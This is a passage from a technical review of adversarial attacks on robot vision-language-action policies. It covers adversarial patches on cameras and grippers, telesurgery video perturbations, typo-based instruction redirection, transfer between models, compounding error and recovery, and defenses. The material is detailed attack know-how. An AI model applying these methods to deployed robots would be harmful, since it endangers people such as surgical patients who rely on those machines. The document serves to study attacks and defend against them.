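A wrist camera makes frames resemble each other much less, because its view changes as the arm moves. Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate how one patch would look to both cameras, so they pasted a separate patch into each image. With these patches, the average failure rate was 65 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 46 percent for π0, compared with 14 and 19 percent under noise. Both models failed less often than OpenVLA, but they differ from it in other ways too, so the second camera may not be the reason.

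The arm can also pass in front of a printed patch. Simulations rarely include this problem, because researchers usually paste the patch onto the finished image, where nothing can cover it.

Changes of angle can also weaken a fixed perturbation. Chen and colleagues compared flat patches with textures that recolour the object the robot handles. Varying the camera angle lowered the flat patches' failure rate on OpenVLA from 100 to 67.4 percent, and rotating the objects lowered it to 63.4 percent. OpenVLA fails about 24 percent of its runs without any attack, so the patches lost nearly half of their effect. The textures still caused failure in at least 80.8 percent of runs, probably because the textures turn with the object.

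Finally, the policy has to find the bowl before the grasp and the plate afterwards, so a patch that hides or mimics a bowl may have little effect once the gripper is holding the real one.

### A fixed perturbation against one renewed on every frame

In June 2026, Jin and colleagues published a direct comparison based on 620 physical trials with a da Vinci research robot. In the debridement task, the robot picks up a piece of foam representing dead tissue and drops it into a container. In the suturing task, it pushes a needle into an artificial wound. The attacker has the policy's weights and can alter the video sent over the network, while a surgeon watches the same video.

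The team computed the fixed perturbation beforehand from 80 recorded demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing, and added it to every frame. They compared it with two methods that make a new perturbation for each frame. One runs a gradient search on the frame, and the other uses a small network, trained in advance, whose changes look like shifts in brightness or contrast. They attacked π0, Diffusion Policy and ACT, a smaller model that also predicts actions in chunks. The table gives successes out of ten trials when the aim was to make the robot fail.

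| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed | New search per frame | Network per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed perturbation cut successes from 25 to 11 out of 30 in debridement, and from 18 to 6 out of 30 in suturing. Random noise had almost no effect, so the drop came from the perturbation's specific pattern. The frames were new to the attacker, since the team put the foam in a random place each time. But both methods that adapted to each frame reduced successes to zero.

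Adding the fixed perturbation took 0.1 milliseconds per frame. The search took at least 84 milliseconds against ACT and about 5 seconds against Diffusion Policy, which visibly slowed the video. ACT therefore gives the fairest comparison between the fixed perturbation and the search. The network needed only 4 to 20 milliseconds, but it didn't have to keep its changes as faint as the other two methods did, so some of its advantage may come from making stronger changes.

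In an informal test, Jin and colleagues had nine students watch recordings of attacked debridement runs and press a key when something looked wrong.

| Perturbation | Time until noticed | How far the instrument had strayed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |
| New search per frame | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Network per frame | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |

The slow video revealed the search. The fixed perturbation went unnoticed longest but moved the instrument least, at under 2 millimetres per second compared with about 8 for the network.

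The team also tried to push one joint in a chosen direction. The fixed perturbation shifted that joint's movement by at most 0.7 percent, although many of the runs still failed. The search did no better, so keeping the perturbation fixed doesn't explain the weak steering.

The fixed perturbation transferred poorly. One made for ACT had little effect on π0 in the same suturing task, and one made from debridement recordings had little effect on suturing. The team says this is because a fixed perturbation can't adapt to observations it wasn't computed on. That makes sense for the change of task, but less so for the change of policy, since both policies see similar images of the same wound. The perturbation probably had little effect on π0 because it was tuned to ACT's weights.

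Two defenses had mixed results on debridement with ACT. JPEG compression raised successes under the fixed perturbation from 6 to 8 out of 10, which could be chance. Successes rose from 0 to 3 under the search and stayed at 0 under the network. After adversarial training, which trains the policy on attacked images, the policy succeeded 3 times both with and without the fixed perturbation, so the perturbation had no visible effect. However, the policy had succeeded 9 times without the perturbation before that training, so the training reduced successes more than the perturbation had.

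### One patch on the gripper

Tae and Lee got a far stronger result from a fixed patch, though only in simulation. Their main target was π0, which uses a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers $A^0$ and turns them into a finished action chunk $A^1$ in ten steps:

$$A^{\tau + 0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $\tau$ is progress from 0 to 1, and $v$ is the direction of change that the network computes from the current numbers and the observation $o$. The patch maximizes the squared difference between $v$ with and without the patch, at the first step only. The remaining nine steps start from numbers that are already wrong.

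The patch is 32 pixels on a side, covers about 2 percent of the wrist camera's image, and lies over the gripper. Tae and Lee computed it from 696 wrist-camera frames recorded in 30 runs of the Spatial tasks. They used it unchanged on all four LIBERO suites, where it ruined 99.8 percent of the runs that π0 would normally complete. A random patch ruined 3.7 percent. The newer π0.5 needed a patch twice as wide, which ruined 99.3 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for a random one. The attack still ruined at least 97 percent on the suites that contributed no frames.

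This is compatible with the trouble that wrist cameras cause, because the patch is on the gripper and the camera is on the same arm. The patch therefore stays at the same place and size in the image while the table moves behind it. A sticker of 2 to 3 centimetres should behave similarly, although Tae and Lee didn't try one.

The way the robot failed also made the attack easier. The robot never picked up the bowl, so the patch never had to work on images of the robot carrying it. In five runs that Tae and Lee examined, the gripper closed after 3.8 steps on average, compared with about 46 without the patch. The arm then kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

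The patch works less well if it has to be faint. When Tae and Lee let each pixel differ from the starting image by up to 5 percent of the full range, the patch ruined at most 8.2 percent of runs. When they allowed 10 percent, it ruined 97 percent of runs. The fixed perturbation in the telesurgery study also had to be faint, which may be one reason it did less damage.

Attacking more of the ten steps made the patch less effective. Its success rate fell from 99.8 percent to 77.5 percent with the first three steps and 79.7 percent with the first five. The gradients for early and late steps partly cancelled, and $R$ fell from 1.00 for the first step alone to 0.45 for all ten. When Tae and Lee removed the conflicting parts of the gradients, patches for the first three or five steps reached 100 percent success. Gradients from frames in different phases of a task might also conflict, in which case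 a patch made from a few similar frames could be stronger than one made from a whole run.

JPEG compression was a decent defense against this patch. At quality settings of about 50 and below, the patch ruined at most 12 percent of runs on Spatial, Object and Goal, though it still ruined 16 to 21 percent on Long. An attacker who accounted for the compression when computing the patch raised its success rate from 2 to 28.7 percent. Compression barely weakened the prefix patch, so the two patches probably work differently.

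### Carrying over to another model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights needs a perturbation that works on unseen models as well as unseen frames. Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, for this purpose. It uses OpenVLA as a stand-in and repeats two stages:

1. Paste the patch into recorded images at a random position and angle, and find faint noise for each image that makes the patch less effective.
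2. Keep the noise and adjust the patch so that it does damage anyway, at new random positions and angles.

The second-stage score mainly rewards a large shift in the image's features, the numbers that the vision encoder passes to the language model. It also rewards the patch for attracting attention and for having features that are closer to words such as "put" and "left" than to the actual instruction.

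In one test, the target model succeeded 61.5 percent of the time under the full attack. Removing the feature-shift terms from the attack raised that rate to 85.75 percent, so they clearly matter. The rate was 62.5 percent without the attention term and 63.5 percent without the word term. With 400 runs per figure, those last two differences from the full attack could easily be chance.

The team gives a mathematical reason for targeting features. Suppose that the target's features are roughly a linear function $A$ of the stand-in's features. If the patch shifts the stand-in's features by $\Delta z$, the shift $\Delta g$ in the target's features obeys:

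$$\|\Delta g\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon_E$$

$\varepsilon_E$ bounds the error of the linear approximation, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any shift. A linear function explained about 65 percent of the variation in the target's features. But if the two models share only some directions, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, and the formula guarantees nothing and helps only if the patch happens to shift the features in a shared direction.

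The next table compares how well three perturbations transferred to other models in simulation. The last column gives the share of normally successful runs that failed under attack, averaged over the LIBERO suites. The figures for the first two attacks are calculated from the success and failure rates that Lu et al. and Chen et al. report.

| Perturbation | Computed on | Used against | Successes lost |
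|---|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 94% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 55% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | OpenVLA | π0 | 7% |
| Object texture | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 65% |
| Object texture | OpenVLA | π0 | 37% |
| Object texture | π0 | π0.5 | 54% |
| Gripper patch (64 pixels) | π0 | π0.5 | 9% |
| Gripper patch (64 pixels) | π0.5 | π0 | 25% |

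In the first row, the UPA-RFAS patch cut the success rate of a close relative of OpenVLA from 98.25 to 5.75 percent, while the best older patch left it at 41.25 percent. Against π0, the UPA-RFAS patch only lowered success from 92 to 86 percent. The gripper patch made nearly every run fail on the model it was computed on, but transferred poorly even between π0 and π0.5.

Object textures transferred best between unrelated models. Every policy has to recognize the object it is supposed to pick up, so a misleading texture on it may be hard for any of them to ignore. Random noise on the object raised failure rates by only 2 to 7 points, so an unfamiliar surface alone doesn't explain the effect.

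Lu and colleagues also made a patch entirely from real-world recordings and tested it in the simulator. It cut the first target's success rate from 98.25 to 40.25 percent, although both the images and the model were new. They call this their physical setting, but the robot in these tests was simulated. In a few trials on a real arm, every attempt with the patch failed, but they report no success rate without it.

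### One frame or a whole run

The textures of Chen and colleagues are also the closest available test of how many frames an attacker needs. One frame was enough for most of the effect on OpenVLA. On newer models, one frame gave 87 percent of the increase in failures achieved with the whole run for OpenVLA-OFT, 82 percent for π0 and 77 percent for π0.5.

Some frames matter more than others. In the team's sample run, the grasp got more than twice the weight of reaching for the object or carrying it, so an attacker who saw only the first 40 frames would miss the most important part. But giving every frame the same weight lowered the failure rate by only six points.

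A texture has an advantage over a patch on the table because it covers the object the policy must locate and moves with it. The single-frame results therefore probably overstate what a table patch could achieve from one frame.

### Instructions that stay the same

An altered instruction is a fixed perturbation because the policy receives the same words at every step. The words can't be covered or seen from a different angle, but the images still change, and a wording that produces the movement the attacker wants with one image may not do so with the next.

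*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, from June 2026, examines whether a small typing error can send a robot to a different goal. In one example, "put the bowl on the stove" becomes "put the bowl on the staove", and the robot puts the bowl on the plate. The altered command must not mention the plate and must remain recognizable as the original.

To find such wordings, the team runs the robot with a candidate and records the images. It then gives the same model those images with the plain instruction "put the bowl on the plate", and scores each candidate by how closely the model's actions under it match those under the plain instruction. The team runs the robot again with the best candidates to collect more images, then repeats the search.

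Across the nine models tested, the attack succeeded in 82.8 to 97.5 percent of episodes and changed an average of 3.4 characters. These figures cover only episodes in which the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly. The search looked for a separate wording for each episode and tested candidates from that episode's starting position. So one wording can work through reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, but these results don't show that it would also work on a different table.

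The team replaced π0.5's internal values for the pieces of "staove" with those for "stove", which removed the pull towards the plate. Doing the same for "put" or "bowl" changed little. The faulty destination enters the model again with every image, which helps explain why the effect lasts.

Text is easier to clean than camera images, which have no list of valid inputs to check against. On the Goal suite, a spelling corrector lowered the attack's success rate against π0.5 from 95.1 to 31.8 percent. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one from a list of known tasks lowered it to 7.4 percent, but also eliminated about 6 percent of normal successes.

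### What the opening frames of one run provide

The attacker in the prefix setting has the right model as well as the right scene, so the poor transfer between models isn't a problem. What the prefix lacks is variety, and averaging over many frames is of little use if they are nearly identical. If the frame-specific parts of the gradients have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth only this many independent ones:

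$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Thirty frames with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent frames, or about 7.7 if the correlation is 0.1. These correlations are illustrative, as none of these studies measured them. In the prefix experiments, the failure rate rose from 59 percent with 10 frames to 81 percent with 30, so the extra frames apparently helped the attack. This may simply be because they showed the arm closer to the bowl, where the patch had to work next.

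The prefix also usually ends before the grasp. Without the patch, π0 first closed its gripper at about step 46 in the five Spatial runs that Tae and Lee examined. If OpenVLA moves at a similar pace, a 30-frame prefix would show only the approach. A patch made from those frames would then have about 16 steps to prevent the grasp, while a patch made from 40 frames would have about six. That could help explain why the older attacks did worse on Spatial with 40 frames than with 30.

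A prefix therefore seems well suited to stopping the robot before it grasps the bowl. The next images look much like the ones the attacker has seen, and if the robot never grasps the bowl, the patch doesn't have to work on images of the robot carrying it. If the grasp succeeds anyway, the patch has to work on images that the prefix didn't cover. A patch that damages the image's features in general might still work, but one that only hides or imitates the bowl probably wouldn't. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues don't report whether their attacked robots failed before or after the grasp, so we can't tell from their results how often the patch worked after it.

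## How early errors carry forward once an attack has begun

A patch doesn't have to work on every later frame if the first few wrong movements it causes leave the robot in a state it can't recover from. The lasting harm from those movements depends on recoverability, the chance that the policy still completes the task from a given state once the perturbation is gone. Most patch studies don't measure recoverability because they leave the patch in view until the run ends.

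### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Early errors can carry forward even without an attack in robots that learn from demonstrations. The policy learns what to do in the states the demonstrator visited. After a mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

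$$J(f) \le J(f^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The learned policy is $f$, the demonstrator is $f^*$, and $\epsilon$ is how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in states the demonstrator visits. In this section $\epsilon$ is an error rate, not a limit on pixel changes. $T$ is squared because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. In some problems the cost grows this fast.

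For a small example, take a policy that goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and is lost from then on. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, its first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of lost steps is therefore:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) = T - \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\right)$$

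This comes to about 23 lost steps in a run of 220 and 115 in a run of 520. The loss is five times as large in a run 2.4 times as long.

Now take a policy that makes mistakes at the same rate but needs only five steps to correct each one. It loses about 1.1 steps in the short run and 2.6 in the long one, so the loss grows only in proportion to length. Ross and colleagues have a bound for this case too:

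$$J(f) \le J(f^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and doesn't depend on $T$. But $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, so the policy has to act correctly there. The paper's training method, DAgger, runs the policy, collects the states it reaches, and asks the demonstrator for the right action in each.

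Suppose a patch raises the mistake rate to 0.05 per step while it is in view. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, eight steps with the patch in view ruin 34 percent of runs, and 40 steps ruin 87 percent. The self-correcting policy loses at most two steps on average in the first case and ten in the second, then continues the task. The same attack can therefore ruin many runs or only delay them slightly, depending on which of these policies a real robot resembles.

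### Small errors in continuous movements

Counting mistakes makes less sense for a policy that outputs continuous values, because its actions nearly always differ slightly from the demonstrator's. The question is whether these small errors grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that early errors can grow exponentially. They construct control problems that look easy, where the effect of any disturbance dies out on its own and the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth. Their result covers methods that learn from demonstrations alone and produce a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and is either deterministic or has the same random noise everywhere. For any such method, there is a problem of this kind where the expected error over $H$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the best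 achievable training error, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130.

The demonstrations fit more than one account of the physics, and corrections that steady the robot under one account destabilize it under another. But if the policy and the physics together are stable, the error in a run is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, no matter how long the run is.

Suppose an attacker's patch pushes the gripper an extra millimetre to the left at each step. One policy removes a tenth of the existing offset at each step, while another makes it 5 percent larger.

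| Policy | Length of attack | Offset when the attack ends | Offset 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects itself | 8 steps | 5.7 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Corrects itself | 40 steps | 9.9 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Amplifies errors | 8 steps | 9.5 mm | 25 mm |
| Amplifies errors | 40 steps | 121 mm | 321 mm |

The amplifying policy does most of the damage itself, and goes on doing it after the patch has gone.

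This is a worst-case theorem about constructed problems, so it doesn't show that VLAs behave this way. In the team's simulations, diffusion policies accumulated less error than a plain network, and executing actions in chunks helped further. Random commands caused larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors didn't build up. Rounding actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding errors can also compound.

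### Taking the patch away

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues measured recoverability directly. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT on the Long and Goal suites with EDPA, Xu and colleagues' patch attack, which scrambles the model's image features. They computed the patches in advance from other runs, so this is a dataset attack. With the patch in view throughout the run, the model's success rate fell from 91 to 9 percent on Long and from 94 to 20 percent on Goal.

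The team then asked what would have happened if someone had removed the patch earlier:

1. Run an episode with the patch and save the complete state of the simulator after each action chunk (eight steps, or 0.4 seconds).
2. Find the chunk at which the patch starts to have a clear effect on the policy's actions.
3. Go back to the saved state at that point, or one, two or five chunks later, and remove the patch.
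4. Let the same policy carry on with clean images and whatever steps the run has left.
5. Do the same for runs with other disturbances, and compare how many succeed.

Step 3 required more data than LIBERO's normal save file contains. The file leaves out the gripper controller's internal command, the image that the policy was about to receive, and some variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. Leaving out the gripper command alone could change the first action after a restart by 0.148, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team saved these items as well and checked that a restored run repeated the original exactly, with the same actions and the same final step. Without that check, some of the measured loss could have come from faulty restarts.

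This table gives the share of runs that still succeeded after the disturbance stopped.

| Suite | Disturbance stops | Adversarial patch | Error in a fixed direction | Error in changing directions | Random patch | No disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Long | 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Long | 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
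| Long | 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Goal | At onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Goal | 1 chunk later | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Goal | 2 chunks later | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Goal | 5 chunks later | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% |

After two seconds of effective attack, nearly two thirds of the runs on Long failed, even though the policy's visual input was back to normal. Each row is based on 69 to 93 runs. All the undisturbed runs succeed, although the model normally fails 6 to 9 percent of the time, so the sample evidently contains only runs that would have succeeded without an attack.

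The rate of loss also rose. On Long, roughly 9 percent of the runs that were still recoverable became unrecoverable in each of the first two chunks after onset, and about 18 percent did in each of the next three. If the risk were constant, the share would stay the same. The numbers are small, but the increase is consistent with compounding error.

A patch computed from the opening frames may need to work for only about 40 steps after it goes in, which makes unfamiliar images less of a problem. Nobody has tested this by removing such a patch partway through a run.

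### What each comparison rules out

The undisturbed runs show that the robot had enough steps left. Every run restarted from the same point in an episode gets the same number of remaining steps, so a shortage of time alone can't explain the failures.

The random patch covers the same part of the image as the adversarial one, but its content is meaningless. On Long, 95.7 percent of runs recover from five chunks of it. Blocking the view therefore accounts for very little of the lasting harm to this model.

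To test whether the adversarial patch simply causes bigger errors, the team measured how far it moved the policy's action at each chunk, averaging the absolute change across the action's numbers. They then showed the policy clean images and added an error of the same size in a new random direction for each chunk. The robot recovered in 89.9 percent of these runs on Long.

But errors partly cancel when their directions change, and a patch may push the same way each time. Under the adversarial patch on Long, the errors at neighbouring chunks had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.37 under the random patch. So the team also tried errors that kept one randomly drawn direction for the whole episode. Recovery was still 87.0 percent, 50.7 points higher than under the adversarial patch (95 percent confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3 points). Recovery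 was higher than under the adversarial patch on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, and the same on the remaining Goal task.

That result matters for the prefix attack, whose trajectory loss pulls the arm in one constant direction. A steady push is evidently not enough by itself, at least at this size and in a random direction. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues instead choose a direction that roughly reverses the arm's movement, which may do more harm.

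### What is left to explain

Wu and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism, but their set-up narrows it down. In the adversarial runs and in both runs with added errors, the robot's action is what the policy would do with a clean image, plus an error of a given size. The runs differ in the direction of the error and how it changes with the situation. For example, the patch may push the arm towards the wrong object, or push harder against some corrections than others.

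Part of the gap could also come from how the team measured the size of the errors. Suppose the patch changes one of an action's seven numbers, a position, by 0.7. The average change is 0.1, the same as if all seven numbers had changed by 0.1. But the single large change moves the gripper about four times as far off course, because most of the spread-out change affects rotation and the gripper's opening. A control that matched the errors number by number would settle this.

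The failures don't appear to involve irreversible damage. No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. On Long, the robot spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene under the adversarial patch, 3.9 under the random patch and 0.5 with no disturbance. On Goal, the robot hardly touched the scene, so knocked-over objects can't be the main reason for the failures there.

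These robots ran out of steps even though they had plenty of time to make up for a delay. If the team used the usual limit of 520 steps on Long, a typical run had more than 400 left when the patch disappeared after five chunks. A policy that still can't finish is probably stuck or wandering in states unlike its training data. Longer limits would show whether any of these robots eventually finish.

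### When the patch begins to bite

The table counts from the onset of the attack's effect, and a patch may be in view well before that. Wu and colleagues place the onset at the first of two consecutive chunks where the patch changes the policy's action more than a random patch does in 95 percent of cases. The median onset was at step 58 on Long and step 10 on Goal. Step 10 was the earliest point they checked, so the effect on Goal may have begun sooner.

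Five chunks after onset is therefore about step 98 on Long and step 50 on Goal. On Long, 22 percent of runs were already beyond recovery at onset, probably because smaller or isolated errors had been moving the arm for some time.

This affects how long an attacker can watch before acting. In the median Long run, an attacker who added this patch at step 41 instead of step 1 would have missed only the period when it had little clear effect. On Goal, an attacker who waited that long would have missed most of the 40 steps that made the majority of runs unrecoverable. A different patch or model could start to show an effect earlier or later.

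### A meaningless patch on OpenVLA

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the original OpenVLA, which is much more sensitive to having its view blocked. On Long it succeeded 54.2 percent of the time without a patch, 24.2 percent with the random patch, and 0.8 percent with the adversarial one. The random patch alone cut its success rate by more than half. For OpenVLA-OFT, the random patch lowered the success rate by 11 points on Long and did not lower it on Goal.

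The random patch also left lasting harm. After the equivalent of five chunks, OpenVLA recovered from it in only 42.4 percent of runs, compared with 3.0 percent (one run out of 33) for the adversarial patch. The gap of 39.4 points has a wide confidence interval (24.2 to 57.6), but it shows that the pattern matters on this model too. The team didn't run the two equal-size error controls on OpenVLA.

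Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar weakness with a plain black rectangle. On five of the ten Long tasks, it cut OpenVLA's success from 57 to 17 percent, with 100 runs in each condition. They give the rectangle's size only as a "strength" of 0.35, so it may have been larger than a normal patch. They also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours, which is odd because the model failed 43 of its 100 clean runs.

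Suppose a study reports that OpenVLA failed 80 percent of its Long runs under a new patch, and compares this only with a clean failure rate of 46 percent. By Wu and colleagues' figures, a meaningless patch could account for about 30 of the 34 added percentage points. The new patch might still be a good attack, but this comparison wouldn't establish that. The study would also need to test a meaningless patch as a control, in the same place as the new one, since a meaningless patch does much less harm in the background.

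### Locked joints and half-finished attacks

Two studies from June 2026 had already shown that longer disturbances do more lasting harm, though without controls of matching size. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes tests that lock one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps and then release it. Success falls as the lock lasts longer. The images were accurate throughout, so bad movements alone can make a policy fail.

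With one joint locked for the whole run, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 42.3 percent of the time and π0.5 48.4 percent, averaged over joints and suites. A locked joint makes some tasks nearly impossible, but extra friction also lowered success substantially, even though it leaves tasks feasible. A small add-on network trained to correct the arm's movements raised the locked-joint success rates only to 46.8 and 55.2 percent.

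*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and keep a running memory of what they have seen. The attacker has full access to the agent and computes a new perturbation for each attacked frame. One test attacks only some of the frames. The scores below are averages over four agents and several attack strengths on four simulated control tasks, and the best possible score is 1. The attack in the last column makes the agent's estimate of the current state conflict with its own prediction.

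| Frames attacked | Random noise | Attack on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| First half of the run | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the run | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Attacking the first half does more harm than attacking the second, although both cover the same number of frames. Either some of the early damage outlasts the attack, or the early frames matter more in these tasks. These agents could carry the damage in their memory as well as in the position of their bodies, and the test can't separate the two. OpenVLA has no such memory, so its losses after a patch disappears can only come from the state of the world.

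Attacking every fourth frame does almost no more harm than noise, which suggests that these agents can recover within three clean frames. A robot facing a printed patch gets few clean frames, except when its arm passes in front of the patch.

### Training a policy to recover

Wu and colleagues also tried to train OpenVLA-OFT to recover with the patch still in view. They collected states from attacked runs and kept the roughly half from which the policy would succeed if the patch were removed but fail if it stayed. Then they trained a small set of added weights, the recovery adapter, to output from the patched image the action that the original policy would output from the clean one. They tested the adapter on patches not used in training.

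For comparison, the team trained other copies of the model in more ordinary ways. They trained one on demonstrations with altered colours and lighting, and another on demonstrations with adversarial patches pasted on, a standard method called adversarial fine-tuning. The table shows how often each copy succeeded when it took over from the original policy one or five chunks after onset.

| Training | Long, 1 chunk | Long, 5 chunks | Goal, 1 chunk | Goal, 5 chunks |
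|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Altered colours and lighting | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

The adapter has no clear advantage over adversarial fine-tuning, and the team doesn't claim one. Differences of a few points mean little with 26 runs on Long and 28 on Goal, repeated for three training seeds. So special recovery data seems unnecessary, but some exposure to adversarial patches is essential. None of the methods noticeably reduced success on clean runs.

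A delay of 1.6 seconds cut the adapter's success by more than half on both suites, a far larger effect than the choice between the two methods. On Goal, the adapter's success rate after five chunks was 39.3 percent, the same as the recovery rate when the team removed the patch at that point. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so the exact match is luck, but their closeness suggests that by then the robot's state limits recovery more than the patch does. On Long, the adapter did worse than removing the patch, with 20.5 percent against 36.2 percent.

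In these tests, the researchers decided when the adapter took over. A working defense would need to detect the attack on its own, within about a second. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognize the last 20 steps before a failure, and tested it on the last 15. Within failed runs, it scored one of those 15 steps higher than an earlier step about 97 percent of the time, but the test runs started from the same positions as the training runs. That figure fell to 69 percent when the disturbance was a shifted camera image instead of a black rectangle. The classifier also raised more than three false alarms per clean run, and a robot that stopped for each one would be slow.

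Other policies are designed to undo their mistakes. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) built CycleVLA, which estimates its progress through each part of a task. Near the end of each part, a separate vision-language model predicts whether the run will fail, and the robot can then back up and try again. This could rescue an arm from a state it couldn't otherwise recover from. But an attack that begins just after one of these checks may have well over two seconds before the next, and if the patch is still in view, the robot will see it again on the second attempt.

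## Is access to the whole trajectory unrealistic?

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call full-trajectory access unrealistic for robots in use. They spend only a few sentences on the point, but it is their main reason for studying the prefix attacker. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An attacker can't see frames that don't exist yet.
2. Nothing else within the attacker's reach can stand in for those frames.
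3. The attacker can see the opening of the run, including the robot's states and actions.
4. The attacker can compute the patch and put it in place before the run ends.
5. So the prefix attacker is the realistic one, and full access is only an upper bound.

The first claim is true. The rest depend on who the attacker is, how often the robot repeats its job and how fast it moves.

### Forecasts and recordings

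The images from step 200 don't exist yet at step 40, but an attacker who has the policy's weights and a decent simulator of the scene could run the policy forward to get a rough idea of them.

Some robots produce the forecast themselves. World-action models, such as those Qi Li and colleagues attacked, sometimes expose their predictions for planning, debugging or safety checks. In one version of the attack, the attacker reads the predictions to keep them looking normal while the robot's actions go wrong. A prefix attacker could use the same predictions to preview frames the camera hasn't taken yet, though only for a limited number of steps.

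Recordings of other runs are a simpler substitute, and patches that Taowen Wang and colleagues computed from such recordings made OpenVLA fail every time. The recordings don't have to show the target robot. In the study by Fan and colleagues, recordings of any safe expert doing the same task were enough, provided the attacker also had a matching environment to practise in. Their attack beat every rival with the same access in 12 test conditions, and in seven of those it also beat attacks that could use the victim's estimates of reward and safety cost. The controllers in this study were not VLAs, but the result shows that recordings can sometimes make up for a lack of access to the model. Fan and colleagues warn that demonstrations released to help others build safer robots also help attackers, and Jin and colleagues warn similarly about surgical datasets and policy weights.

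A deployed robot, however, has its own table, lighting and camera, and often its own version of the model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes VLAs as already in use in manufacturing, service delivery and farming, but little public evidence shows which model any particular commercial robot runs. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 have public weights, and Nvidia presents GR00T N1 as an open model. But Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots built on large pretrained models, that practical systems increasingly rely on closed services and third-party components. They make this point about defenses that require the weights, but it applies equally to attacks that do.

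How much these differences protect a robot varies a lot. Tae and Lee's gripper patch barely transferred from π0 to π0.5. But Qi Li and colleagues found that perturbations made on one world-action model came within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of those made directly on the target, although the two models were closely related.

An unfamiliar model is just as much of a problem for the prefix attacker, who needs gradients through the model the robot runs. If a company has fine-tuned that model, the attacker has to get the fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning normally requires recordings of the robot doing its job, so someone who can copy the weights may well find the recordings too. If the company runs a public model unchanged, the attacker can often download its training data. The opening frames help the attacker most when a familiar model is working in an unfamiliar room, and even then the attacker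 could combine them with public recordings.

### Who sees states and attention maps but no earlier runs?

The prefix attacker knows nearly everything about the first $K$ steps, including the model's attention maps, but nothing from any earlier run, which is an odd combination.

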